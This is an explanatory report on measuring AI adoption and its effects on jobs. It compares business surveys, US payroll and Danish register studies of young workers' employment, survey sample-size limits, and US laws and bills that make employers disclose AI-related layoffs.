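Allen attributes much of the gap between 18% and 78% to firm size, but weighting by employment accounts for only 14 of the 60 points. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of the workers covered. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta weights the results of its Survey of Business Uncertainty by employment and gets a much larger share of its answers from big firms. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census data by employment, the rate rose from 18% to 32%, so most of the gap must have other causes.

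The U.S. Census Bureau's figure may differ from the Atlanta survey's partly because different people answer the questions. The Atlanta survey goes to senior executives, who should know about their company's AI projects but may also feel pressure to report some. The person who fills in the Census form at a large company may not know whether the marketing department uses AI. The Census form lets respondents choose "do not know", and 10% to 11% did so in late 2025. The bureau includes those answers in the total when it calculates percentages. Excluding them would raise the share of businesses using AI from 18% to about 20%, so they explain little of the difference. Respondents who wrongly answered "no" could explain more.

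The survey of workers also suggests that the Census count is too low. It found that 41% of workers used generative AI at work. In the Census supplement, the firms that reported any use of AI by their workers employed 41% of the workforce. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone in those firms used AI, which is unlikely. The two surveys cover slightly different groups, since the Census Bureau leaves out public administration, but this difference is probably too small to reconcile the figures.

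Payment records don't depend on what survey respondents know, but they have other weaknesses. More than half of the businesses in the records of Ramp, a company that provides payment cards and expense software, paid for an AI product in September 2026. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, described this as more than half of all businesses, but the figure covers only those in Ramp's records, as Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026*. Ramp's customers may be more interested in new software than the average business. Payment records also omit the use of free chatbots and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

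McKinsey's figure is even less suitable as a national rate. It comes from 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

The Census survey has by far the best sample for estimating the share of US businesses that use AI, and Allen recommends it for that purpose. Its estimate is probably somewhat low, but officials could still follow the trend if the undercount is steady and the question stays the same.

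### Comparing countries

These problems also affect comparisons between countries. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys only enterprises with at least ten employees, whereas most US firms have fewer than five. Excluding the smallest firms would probably change the US rate little, because they use AI about as often as firms with 20 to 49 employees. Differences in how the question is worded are harder to adjust for. The rewording in November 2025 raised the US rate by more than half, so a gap of a few percentage points between two countries could come entirely from differences in their questionnaires.

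Asking the same questions in several countries is more reliable. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) did this in a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Across the four countries, 69% of firms were using AI. This figure is closer to the Atlanta survey's than to the Census Bureau's because the answers come from executives.

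Britain also has a government study that measures more than whether a business uses AI. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (2026), combines a survey with in-depth interviews. It covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how often they use it, how much the business spends on it, and its effect on costs and productivity.

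### What an adoption rate cannot show

A business that used AI only once in two weeks still counts as a user in the Census survey. A bakery that asked a chatbot for one slogan counts the same as an insurer that uses AI on every claim. In the survey of workers, 41% used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

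The rate also doesn't measure how well the AI works. The insurer would answer yes whether its system settles claims correctly in minutes or rejects valid ones. To find out which, an official would need a sample of decisions and someone able to check them.

Although 69% of the firms in the four-country survey used AI, nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

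An adoption rate will become less useful as it approaches 100%. Once nearly every firm reports using AI, the rate can hardly rise, even if an insurer goes from using AI on one claim in ten to using it on all of them.

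## What payroll and register data show about lost jobs

Even if a quarter of US businesses use AI, they may not employ fewer people because of it. Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because AI does work that people did. Researchers look for it in administrative data and payroll companies' records. The two best-known studies seem to disagree. One found that young Americans in occupations exposed to AI are falling behind their peers, while the other found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark.

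### Exposure scores

A payroll record gives a worker's job title but doesn't show whether anybody uses AI in the job, so many researchers rank occupations by their exposure to AI. A common set of scores comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Eloundou and colleagues. They had people and GPT-4 judge, for each work task in the O\*NET catalogue, whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. A task counts fully if the model alone could do this and counts half if the model would need extra software. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and a model could speed up three of them alone and another four with extra software, the occupation's score is (3 + 4 × ½) ÷ 10, or 0.5.

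US states have started to use such scores. In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Oak Ridge National Laboratory published the Iceberg Index, which describes 151 million US workers by their skills, estimates which of those skills existing AI tools could perform, and weights the result by wages. The exposed work in computing and technology jobs, where AI use is easiest to see, is worth 2.2% of US wages. Adding administrative, financial and professional work brings the total to 11.7%, or about $1.2 trillion. Tennessee, North Carolina and Utah helped check the model against their own data, and Tennessee cited the index in its AI workforce plan.

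The index doesn't measure the share of workers whom AI could already replace, although some headlines reported the 11.7% that way. The same total could come from a few occupations that AI could do entirely or from about an eighth of everybody's work, and in the second case AI might not be able to take over any whole job. Even where AI saves labour, the effect on employment depends on how customers respond. If accountants need 25% less time for each tax return, and lower prices bring in a third more returns, they work as many hours as before (0.75 × 4/3 = 1).

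A state can reasonably use the index to decide where to look, such as counties with many payroll clerks. It would then need employment records to find out whether those clerks are losing work.

### Young workers in US payroll records

ADP runs the payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of those firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

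Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore put young workers' employment in the exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the others (for every 100 workers at the start, 89 instead of 110). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment grew by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread job loss.

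The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers left exposed jobs at a lower rate than before, so a government that counted only layoffs would have missed the change. Base pay hardly changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The study's three headline figures aren't directly comparable. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a relative decline of 13% in its first version, in August 2025, and 16% in its November 2025 version, both after controlling for changes at each firm. The 19% figure has no such controls. Without them, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four points in a year, not six.

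#### What the firm controls remove

Suppose a retailer loses a big contract and cuts a tenth of its staff in March, in every kind of job. If such retailers employ many young office workers, the cut will look like an effect of AI exposure. A firm-by-time control prevents this by giving each firm its own baseline for each month. The retailer's March baseline already includes the cut, so the estimate reflects only whether its exposed jobs shrank more than its other jobs. A second control accounts for each firm's usual mix of jobs.

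These controls can't remove a shock that hits one kind of job within a firm. For example, a bank that cancels its software projects because borrowing has become expensive will stop hiring programmers but keep hiring tellers. The controls also hide some effects that AI might have. If AI lets a firm shrink every department equally, or lets a small new company take business from a large old one, a comparison of jobs within each firm will not show it.

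In the 2026 revision, the estimates with firm controls still pointed to a decline for young workers, but their precision varied with the choice of firms. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that these estimates had become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. The simple 19% gap is easier to reproduce but rules out fewer other explanations.

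### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of those explanations by comparing about 600 occupations over the same period, using data from firms with records back to 2018. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

| Characteristics of occupations taken into account | Difference in employment growth |
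|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so higher borrowing costs could have caused a slump that people blamed on AI. The table suggests that they explain very little of it. Construction, for instance, is sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. This test is limited because the sensitivity scores come from data before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may not capture how the 2022 increases affected software companies. But the gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

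Earlier over-hiring is a better explanation for part of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, had risen 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the pandemic boom, which was undone by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards and took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level. Removing technology firms or computer occupations from the data makes little difference, so a correction in the technology industry can't fully explain the decline. Still, Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before chatbots could have affected them.

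Education is the most serious difficulty. Controlling for it halves the gap from 18 points to 9, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 19. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, while graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, the 9-point figure is the better one. But AI may be replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect and the 18-point figure is better. The payroll records can't show which explanation is right. Among occupations with few graduates, the exposed ones also did worse for workers up to age 30, so trouble among graduates can't be the only cause.

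Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Remote work may make firms less willing to train beginners, because nobody can supervise them in person. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it explained little, but Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much of the link.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations with more automated use, by about 10% for each standard deviation, but had no clear link with collaborative use. High interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern, so it points more directly to AI than the other evidence does, though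 the occupations also differ in many other ways.

#### ADP's clients and the rest of the country

ADP's sample has a larger share of big firms and of jobs exposed to AI than the US economy as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the sample grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the difference was only 2.2 points and could have been zero.

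The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where they show gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates the population in 2024, which may account for some of the discrepancy. Multiplying the 19% by the number of young Americans in exposed jobs would not give a reliable national total, because some of the missing jobs may have moved to firms that ADP doesn't serve.

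### Adopters and non-adopters in Denmark

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support, accountancy and teaching, to find out who used AI. Statistics Denmark, the national statistical office, sent invitations to workers' official digital mailboxes and linked the answers to tax-based registers of everyone's monthly pay, hours and occupation. The late 2024 survey went to 115,000 workers, and about 25,000 at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers.

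The comparison is between chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation. Suppose a lawyer who uses a chatbot earned 40,000 kroner a month before ChatGPT and earns 42,000 now, while a similar lawyer who doesn't use one went from 36,000 to 37,800. Both have had a 5% rise. The user earns 11% more, but the gap was the same before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that using AI raised pay. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from the other's.

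Chatbot users earned 4% more than comparable non-users, or 9% more if their employer encouraged use, but these advantages predated ChatGPT. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), the revised version of Humlum and Vestergaard's paper, rules out average effects above 2% in either direction on users' pay and hours as of December 2024. The result held for daily users and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day.

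Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces. The roughly 43% that encouraged staff to use chatbots had no unusual change in total hours, hiring or departures. But around 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that actively supported the tools had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with about 8% of users elsewhere. Users were also more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation.

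The design compares people within an occupation, so it misses any effect shared by the whole occupation. If every law firm stopped recruiting trainees because partners expected AI to do their work, firms that used chatbots and firms that didn't would look the same. The difference between the groups was also modest in some cases. Even where employers offered no encouragement, tools or training, 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work.

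Humlum and Vestergaard found that the 11 occupations they studied kept a steady 20% of all Danish hours and pay, and that 99.5% of non-users said AI had not affected their earnings. Both findings are good evidence against a large general effect on people with jobs, but they aren't much evidence about the effect on young people who never got one.

### Whether the two studies conflict

| | United States | Denmark |
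|---|---|---|
| Comparison | More exposed and less exposed occupations | Users and non-users within exposed occupations |
| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Pay | Little difference in base pay | No effect above 2% |
| Total employment | No widespread loss | No effect above 2% on hours at workplaces that encouraged AI |
| Young workers | 19% gap | Decline in several exposed occupations, but no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI |
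| What the comparison can't rule out | Other causes that affect exposed occupations | Effects of AI on a whole occupation |

The results conflict less than the titles suggest. Both studies found stable pay and no broad loss of work. Humlum and Vestergaard also found the same fall in early-career employment in several AI-exposed Danish occupations. They disagree that AI caused it, because the fall was no steeper at workplaces that had adopted chatbots.

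In their figures, young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, the data rule out an effect larger than 0.33 points. Since 43% of workplaces did so, adoption could account for at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points, just under a quarter of the fall.

These results have at least two possible explanations. Something other than AI may be reducing the hiring of young people in both countries. Or firms may have stopped hiring beginners because they expected AI to improve, which comparing AI users with non-users can't detect if both groups did so. The later end date of the US data doesn't explain the difference by itself, because the ADP gap was already large in 2024. But the Danish result offers little reassurance about the two years since, because AI systems in 2024 could do far less than those of 2026.

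The US researchers can't repeat the Danish test, because ADP removes the names of firms from its data. But they found that the decline for exposed young workers was steepest, at about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. That fits an AI effect, although those states may differ in other ways too.

### Newer evidence from government records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), from the US Census Bureau, makes a similar comparison using government records that link workers to employers, so the results don't depend on who buys ADP's services. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries, taken state by state, and stayed stable in less exposed ones. The main cause was a drop in hiring, which began immediately.

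The immediate drop is evidence both for and against AI as the cause. It closely matches ChatGPT's release date, but few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months. Tucker also found some signs of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic, and estimated that interest rate changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover without the lost jobs coming back. If an industry with 100 young workers used to hire 20 a year, its rate was 20%. If it now has 88 and hires 17 or 18, the rate is about 20% again, even though the industry has 12 fewer young workers.

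Another Census Bureau paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), followed new graduates by field of study. Those with the most exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. This may help explain why the ADP records show so little change in pay. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop lowers the average pay of computer science graduates but not of programmers, so a government that tracks wages only by occupation would miss the loss.

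Data on online freelancers show lost work earlier, because clients can stop hiring them at short notice. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another study found that demand fell for writing and translation but rose by 24% for machine-learning programming.

#### Yale's tracking of the occupational mix

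To test whether AI is changing what Americans do for a living, the Budget Lab at Yale University measures how far the mix of occupations has moved since ChatGPT's release and compares this with earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet. For example, if clerks fell from 40% to 35% of workers and nurses rose from 60% to 65%, the change would be 5%, because that share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the old mix. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's 14 October update found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, and that changes in the occupational mix did not clearly track AI's arrival.

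This is useful evidence against a sudden upheaval, but the decline that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe would barely change the measure. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs therefore equals at most about 0.6% of all workers. The mix of occupations can also change without AI, or stay the same while firms replace young programmers with older ones.

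#### A weak market for all young people

Other economists think a general shortage of openings causes most of the trouble. Employers have been hiring little and firing little, which protects people who have jobs but shuts out those looking for their first. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) names low hiring as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties and finds no large AI-related losses in high-tech industries.

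In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, Rodgers and Kassens compared several causes of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24, including weak demand for labour, fewer factory jobs and rising demand for AI jobs. According to Higher Ed Dive, they attributed about a third of the rise to growing demand for AI skills. This effect differs from displacement, because an employer who wants applicants to know AI may turn away a school-leaver without having automated anything.

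Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* goes further and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. That now seems too cautious about whether the pattern exists, since private payrolls, US government records and Danish registers all show young workers losing ground in jobs or industries exposed to AI. Its caution about the cause is fair. The evidence is good enough to justify watching this group closely, but not to estimate how many of the missing jobs were lost to AI.

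### How many people a survey needs

Many of these disagreements come from small samples. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study by Chandar, one of the three researchers behind the ADP study. Chandar's study used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, and found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to look at young workers by occupation in the same survey, the results were too noisy to be very useful.

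A simple formula gives the smallest change in a rate that a survey can reliably detect between two periods:

smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the starting rate and n is the number of people who answer in each period. The square root measures how much the difference between two samples varies by chance. Multiplying it by 2.8 gives the size of change that a survey has an 80% chance of detecting, with a 5% chance of a false positive when nothing has changed.

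If an occupation has 5% unemployment (p = 0.05) and 150 people from it answer in each period, the smallest rise the survey can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(0.095 ÷ 150), or about 7 percentage points, an increase from 5% to about 12%.

| Respondents in each period | Smallest detectable change at 5% unemployment |
|---|---|
| 150 | 7.0 points |
| 1,500 | 2.2 points |
| 7,400 | 1.0 point |
| 30,000 | 0.5 points |

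A survey with ten times as many respondents is only about three times as sensitive, because sensitivity grows with the square root of the sample size. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) put new graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026, up from 4.0% three years earlier. By the formula, a survey would need about 2,350 new graduates in each period to detect a rise of that size.

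Studies of AI usually need even more people, because comparing the change in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs adds two samples and more chance variation. With 1,500 people in each of the four samples, the smallest detectable difference rises from 2.2 points to about 3.2. Real surveys also use clustered samples and repeat interviews with some households, so the formula is only a guide.

A finding of "no significant effect" from a small sample may mean only that the sample was too small to detect one. The Danish study is more informative because it gives an upper limit of 2% on the size of the effect. A government could ask researchers on every study it commissions to give such a limit, and to state before they begin how large an effect must be for the study to detect it.

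### The US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the US Labor Department, publishes the unemployment rate and also projects employment ten years ahead. Its analysts consider how a technology could affect demand for each occupation and adjust the projections accordingly. They generally assume that technology changes employment gradually, as it has in the past.

In the *Monthly Labor Review* in early 2025, the bureau explained how it had allowed for AI in its projections for 2023 to 2033. It expected total employment to grow by 4.0%, but employment of insurance claims adjusters to fall by 4.4%, because AI can help assess damage from photographs. It expected employment of software developers to grow by 17.9%, because it thought businesses would want more software, including AI systems, even if each developer produced more. These projections cover whole occupations,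 so the one for software developers could prove correct even if firms hired hardly any beginners.

The bureau has had trouble maintaining its ordinary statistics. In the early 2010s, about 90% of the households it approached for the Current Population Survey took part, and by 2025 fewer than 70% did. For a group with 1,500 people in the intended sample, a drop in participation from 90% to 68% raises the smallest detectable change in the unemployment rate from 2.3 percentage points to 2.7. Missing answers can also bias the result, as in the survey of businesses, because a young man who has just lost his job and moved back in with his parents is easy to miss.

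The bureau lost staff under a federal hiring freeze in 2025 and stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo. That autumn's government shutdown kept it from conducting the October household survey, leaving the first gap in the monthly unemployment rate since the series began in 1948. Statisticians can't recover the missing figure because people can't reliably remember months later whether they were looking for work in a particular week.

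The bureau's independence has also come into question. On 1 August 2025, President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report that also cut earlier estimates by 258,000 jobs. He said the figures were rigged but offered no evidence. Such revisions are normal because many employers send their figures late. The government also wants to speed up AI adoption, so a statistician who finds that AI is eliminating jobs now has reason to worry about the consequences of publishing that finding.

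More money for the same surveys would not fill every gap. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) describes what federal sources cover on unemployment, wages, job openings and firms' use of AI, and where they fall short. Brynjolfsson and colleagues would want frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. Denmark's registers come close. In the United States, the wage records that employers file with most states leave out occupation, so Tucker had to compare industries. Adding occupation to those records would give employers some extra work, but would let officials follow young programmers or paralegals nationwide without depending on one payroll company's clients.

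## Laws that ask employers to report AI layoffs

Payroll records can show that a company employs fewer clerks than it used to, but not why. Several American legislatures have tried to find out by having employers state whether AI played a part in a layoff. New York State was the first to do so, and no employer reported that AI had played a part in the first year.

### New York's checkbox

US employers planning a large layoff usually have to warn workers and officials under the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act or a similar state law. New York requires 90 days' notice. According to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), employers there must give notice of plant closings, layoffs of 250 or more full-time employees, and layoffs of 25 or more who make up at least 33% of a site's staff. A company with 1,000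 full-time employees at one site could therefore lay off 249 of them without filing a notice.

In March 2025, on Governor Kathy Hochul's instructions, New York's labour department added a checkbox to its WARN Act form. Employers must tick it if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then name the technology. Hochul had also proposed requiring employers whose layoffs were due to AI to give the workers access to training and support, according to SHRM's *Proposed AI Disclosure Under New York's WARN Act*. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) mentions no such duty in its account of the form now in use.

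By May 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices, and National Law Review found that none had blamed AI or automation. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) repeated that finding in December without a newer count.

Some of the 160 companies probably answered untruthfully, because the question covers every kind of automation, including warehouse robots and self-service tills, and at least one of these is likely to have contributed to a large layoff during the year. If all the companies did answer truthfully, the result would be strong evidence that AI seldom causes mass layoffs in New York. If technology had contributed to 2% of the layoffs, the chance that 160 honest companies would all leave the box empty would be 0.98 to the power of 160, or about 4%.

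The form itself may be part of the problem. The legislature never wrote the question into the WARN statute, so, as National Law Review points out, employers may wonder whether they have to answer, what counts as automation, and whether it must be the only cause. (Gutstein and Uddin call the box mandatory.)

### Newer laws and bills

| Measure | Status | Who reports | Link to AI that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
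| New York's WARN question | In use since March 2025 | Employers filing layoff notices | Technology "contributed" |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 | Employers filing layoff notices | Layoffs "related to" AI or another technological change |
| California's SB 951 | Signed in September 2026, starts in July 2027 | Employers filing layoff notices | "In whole or in substantial part" |
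| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Passed by the legislature, unsigned in early September 2026 | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones | "In full or in part" |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Before Congress | Publicly traded companies, federal agencies and some private companies | "Substantially due" |

Connecticut's law removes one of the ambiguities in New York's by requiring every notice to state whether the layoffs are related to AI. California's law has the employer first decide whether AI is a substantial cause of the layoffs. If it is, the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) requires the employer to put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its notice. The employer must also list the number, occupations and locations of the workers affected, the job functions that AI will take over, and the type of AI.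 An employer that decides AI is not a substantial cause adds nothing. California will publish a summary every quarter.

Earlier drafts of SB 951 would also have made employers notify the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, shows that legislators dropped this requirement. The state must instead deliver a single report on AI and hiring by January 2028. The change matters because the payroll studies found that young Americans' employment suffered mainly through reduced hiring, which layoff notices don't record.

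New York's pending act would cover some of that loss. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), would have businesses estimate each year how many employees AI had displaced, how many it had led them to hire, and how many vacated positions they had left empty because of it. Businesses would also describe what they use AI for, how often, and with what human oversight. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) presents the results as a guide for spending on training. Legislators were still urging the governor to act on the bill in September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

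#### The federal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in the US Senate in November 2025. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, employers would report four numbers to the Labor Department:

- people laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work
- people hired because of AI
- recently occupied positions left unfilled because AI had taken over the work
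- people in retraining because of AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end, and would analyse the net effect on jobs every second quarter. The net figure could hide layoffs. If a bank laid off 100 clerks and hired 100 AI engineers, it would show no net loss, though few of the clerks could take the new jobs.

The third number would reflect some of the hiring freezes that notices miss, but only for positions that someone had recently held. A growing firm that never creates junior jobs would have nothing to report. The bill also sets no penalty for failing to report.

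The Senate sent the bill to its Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026, and in December Giella still listed the proposal among the bills before Congress. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### How wording changes the count

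Suppose an insurer lays off 1,000 people in four groups.

| Group | Layoffs | Reason | Layoffs that would have happened without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice clerks | 100 | AI took over all their work | 0 |
| Claims handlers | 250 | AI took over much of the work, and the insurer sold fewer policies | 100 |
| Call-centre agents | 350 | A large client left, and AI now answers some calls | 280 |
| Branch staff | 300 | The insurer closed a branch for unrelated reasons | 300 |

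If AI has to be the sole cause, the insurer reports 100 layoffs. If AI has to be the main cause, it adds the claims handlers and reports 350. If any contribution is enough, it adds the call-centre agents too and reports 700.

California's legislators considered versions close to the first two of these tests. An early draft of SB 951 covered jobs eliminated "in whole or primarily" by AI or other automation, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Reuters (2026) reported that by June 2026 the test had narrowed to layoffs "caused in whole" by such technology. Under the final wording, "in substantial part", the insurer could report either 350 or 700, depending on whether it considers a small share of the cause substantial. It could also report nothing if it decided that the layoff as a whole was mainly about the client and the branch. On New York's form, the insurer would tick one box.

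None of these figures is the number of jobs lost because of AI. The insurer would have laid off 680 people without AI, so AI caused 320 of its layoffs. The insurer can't observe that number directly, because it would have to know how many people it would have laid off without AI.

### Challenger's monthly count

The most widely quoted US figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers announced and sorts them by the reason cited, such as restructuring, closure, economic conditions or AI. It does not estimate what would have happened without AI. The company's *Challenger Report* (2025) blurs the difference between the reason an employer gives and the actual cause when it switches from cuts for which employers "cited" AI to cuts for which AI "is responsible".

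In the first 11 months of 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025. Total announced job cuts fell by 41%, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). AI may have displaced more people in 2026, or employers may have become more willing to cite it. For example, a company that cuts jobs as it reorganises around new software could truthfully give the reason as "restructuring" one year and "AI" the next.

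The monthly figures vary widely. In May, AI was the most cited reason for US job cuts for the third month running (Revell, 2026, *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*). The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported 20,992 job cuts attributed to AI in November, more than 16 times October's number (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). October's count was therefore at most about 1,300, or 3% of that month's cuts, compared with 28% in November.

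A few large announcements can produce such a jump. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, had more announced cuts that month than any other state, so the count for that month probably included much of a plan that will take several years. Some of those jobs may survive if the automation works less well than expected.

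### Why employers might say yes or no

A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is cutting jobs because AI has made it more efficient. This makes bad news look like good management, and few investors can check it. The company has the opposite incentive when it fills in a public form that its workers, their union and local politicians will read. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a company that sells layoff-management software, told Bloomberg that attributing layoffs to AI carried "real reputational risk", according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

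One company could therefore credit AI in a letter to shareholders and leave New York's box empty. This may help explain why employers attribute 21% of announced cuts nationally to AI but don't cite it in any of their New York notices, although the two sources count different things. Averaging the two would not give the true figure, because nobody knows how large either bias is. The biases can also change. If the public grows angrier about AI, employers may stop mentioning it, and the official count would fall even if AI were displacing more workers.

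Employers have another reason to deny that AI caused a layoff if admitting it costs them money. A second New York bill, the automation displacement protection act, would give workers displaced by AI a 90-day transition with continued work or pay, or a place in a retraining programme. Employers could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day for wilful violations. These may be good protections, but an employer could avoid them by blaming the economy for the layoffs. If the state paid for retraining whatever the cause of the layoff, workers would still get help and employers would have less reason to hide AI's role.

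Managers may also not know whether AI caused a layoff. Head office might cut every department's budget by 10% because it expects AI to save money, leaving each department to choose whom to lay off before it has bought any AI. A department head would then truthfully give the budget as the reason. The federal bill refers to AI replacing or automating the work, which leaves it unclear whether layoffs made in expectation of AI would count.

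Confidential surveys avoid some of this pressure. In the Census Bureau's survey last winter, about 2% of firms using AI said it had reduced their employment, so some employers will report cuts when nobody publishes their names. The federal bill would let the Labor Department add its questions to an existing survey, including one run by the Census Bureau. But only private companies could submit their answers confidentially, and the bill's provision for publishing the underlying data could make listed companies as cautious as New York's employers have been.

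### Asking for facts instead of causes

Governments could instead ask employers for facts they know. Each quarter, employers might report how many people they employ, hire and lose in each occupation, and when they began using AI for particular tasks. Statisticians would then estimate AI's effect on employment.

Suppose 200 insurers start using AI to process claims and another 200 do not. Over the next year, the number of claims handlers falls from 10,000 to 9,000 in the first group and from 10,000 to 9,700 in the second. If the groups were otherwise similar, AI reduced employment in the first group by about 700 jobs, or 7% of the original total. This estimate includes jobs that disappeared because employers didn't replace workers who left, and it doesn't require managers to judge whether AI was the cause.

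Officials could check the headcounts against payrolls and the AI dates against software contracts. An employer could still misreport them, but a false headcount is much easier to prove than a false motive. The idea also fits advice from Challenger and the labour-market data company Lightcast that employers' plans should name the work that AI changes (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026).

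Like the Danish study, this method would miss a drop in hiring that affected AI users and non-users equally. Insurers that adopt AI early may also differ from the others. For example, they may already have been planning to shrink. The method also needs a stable definition of "using AI", which the Census Bureau's question has lacked.

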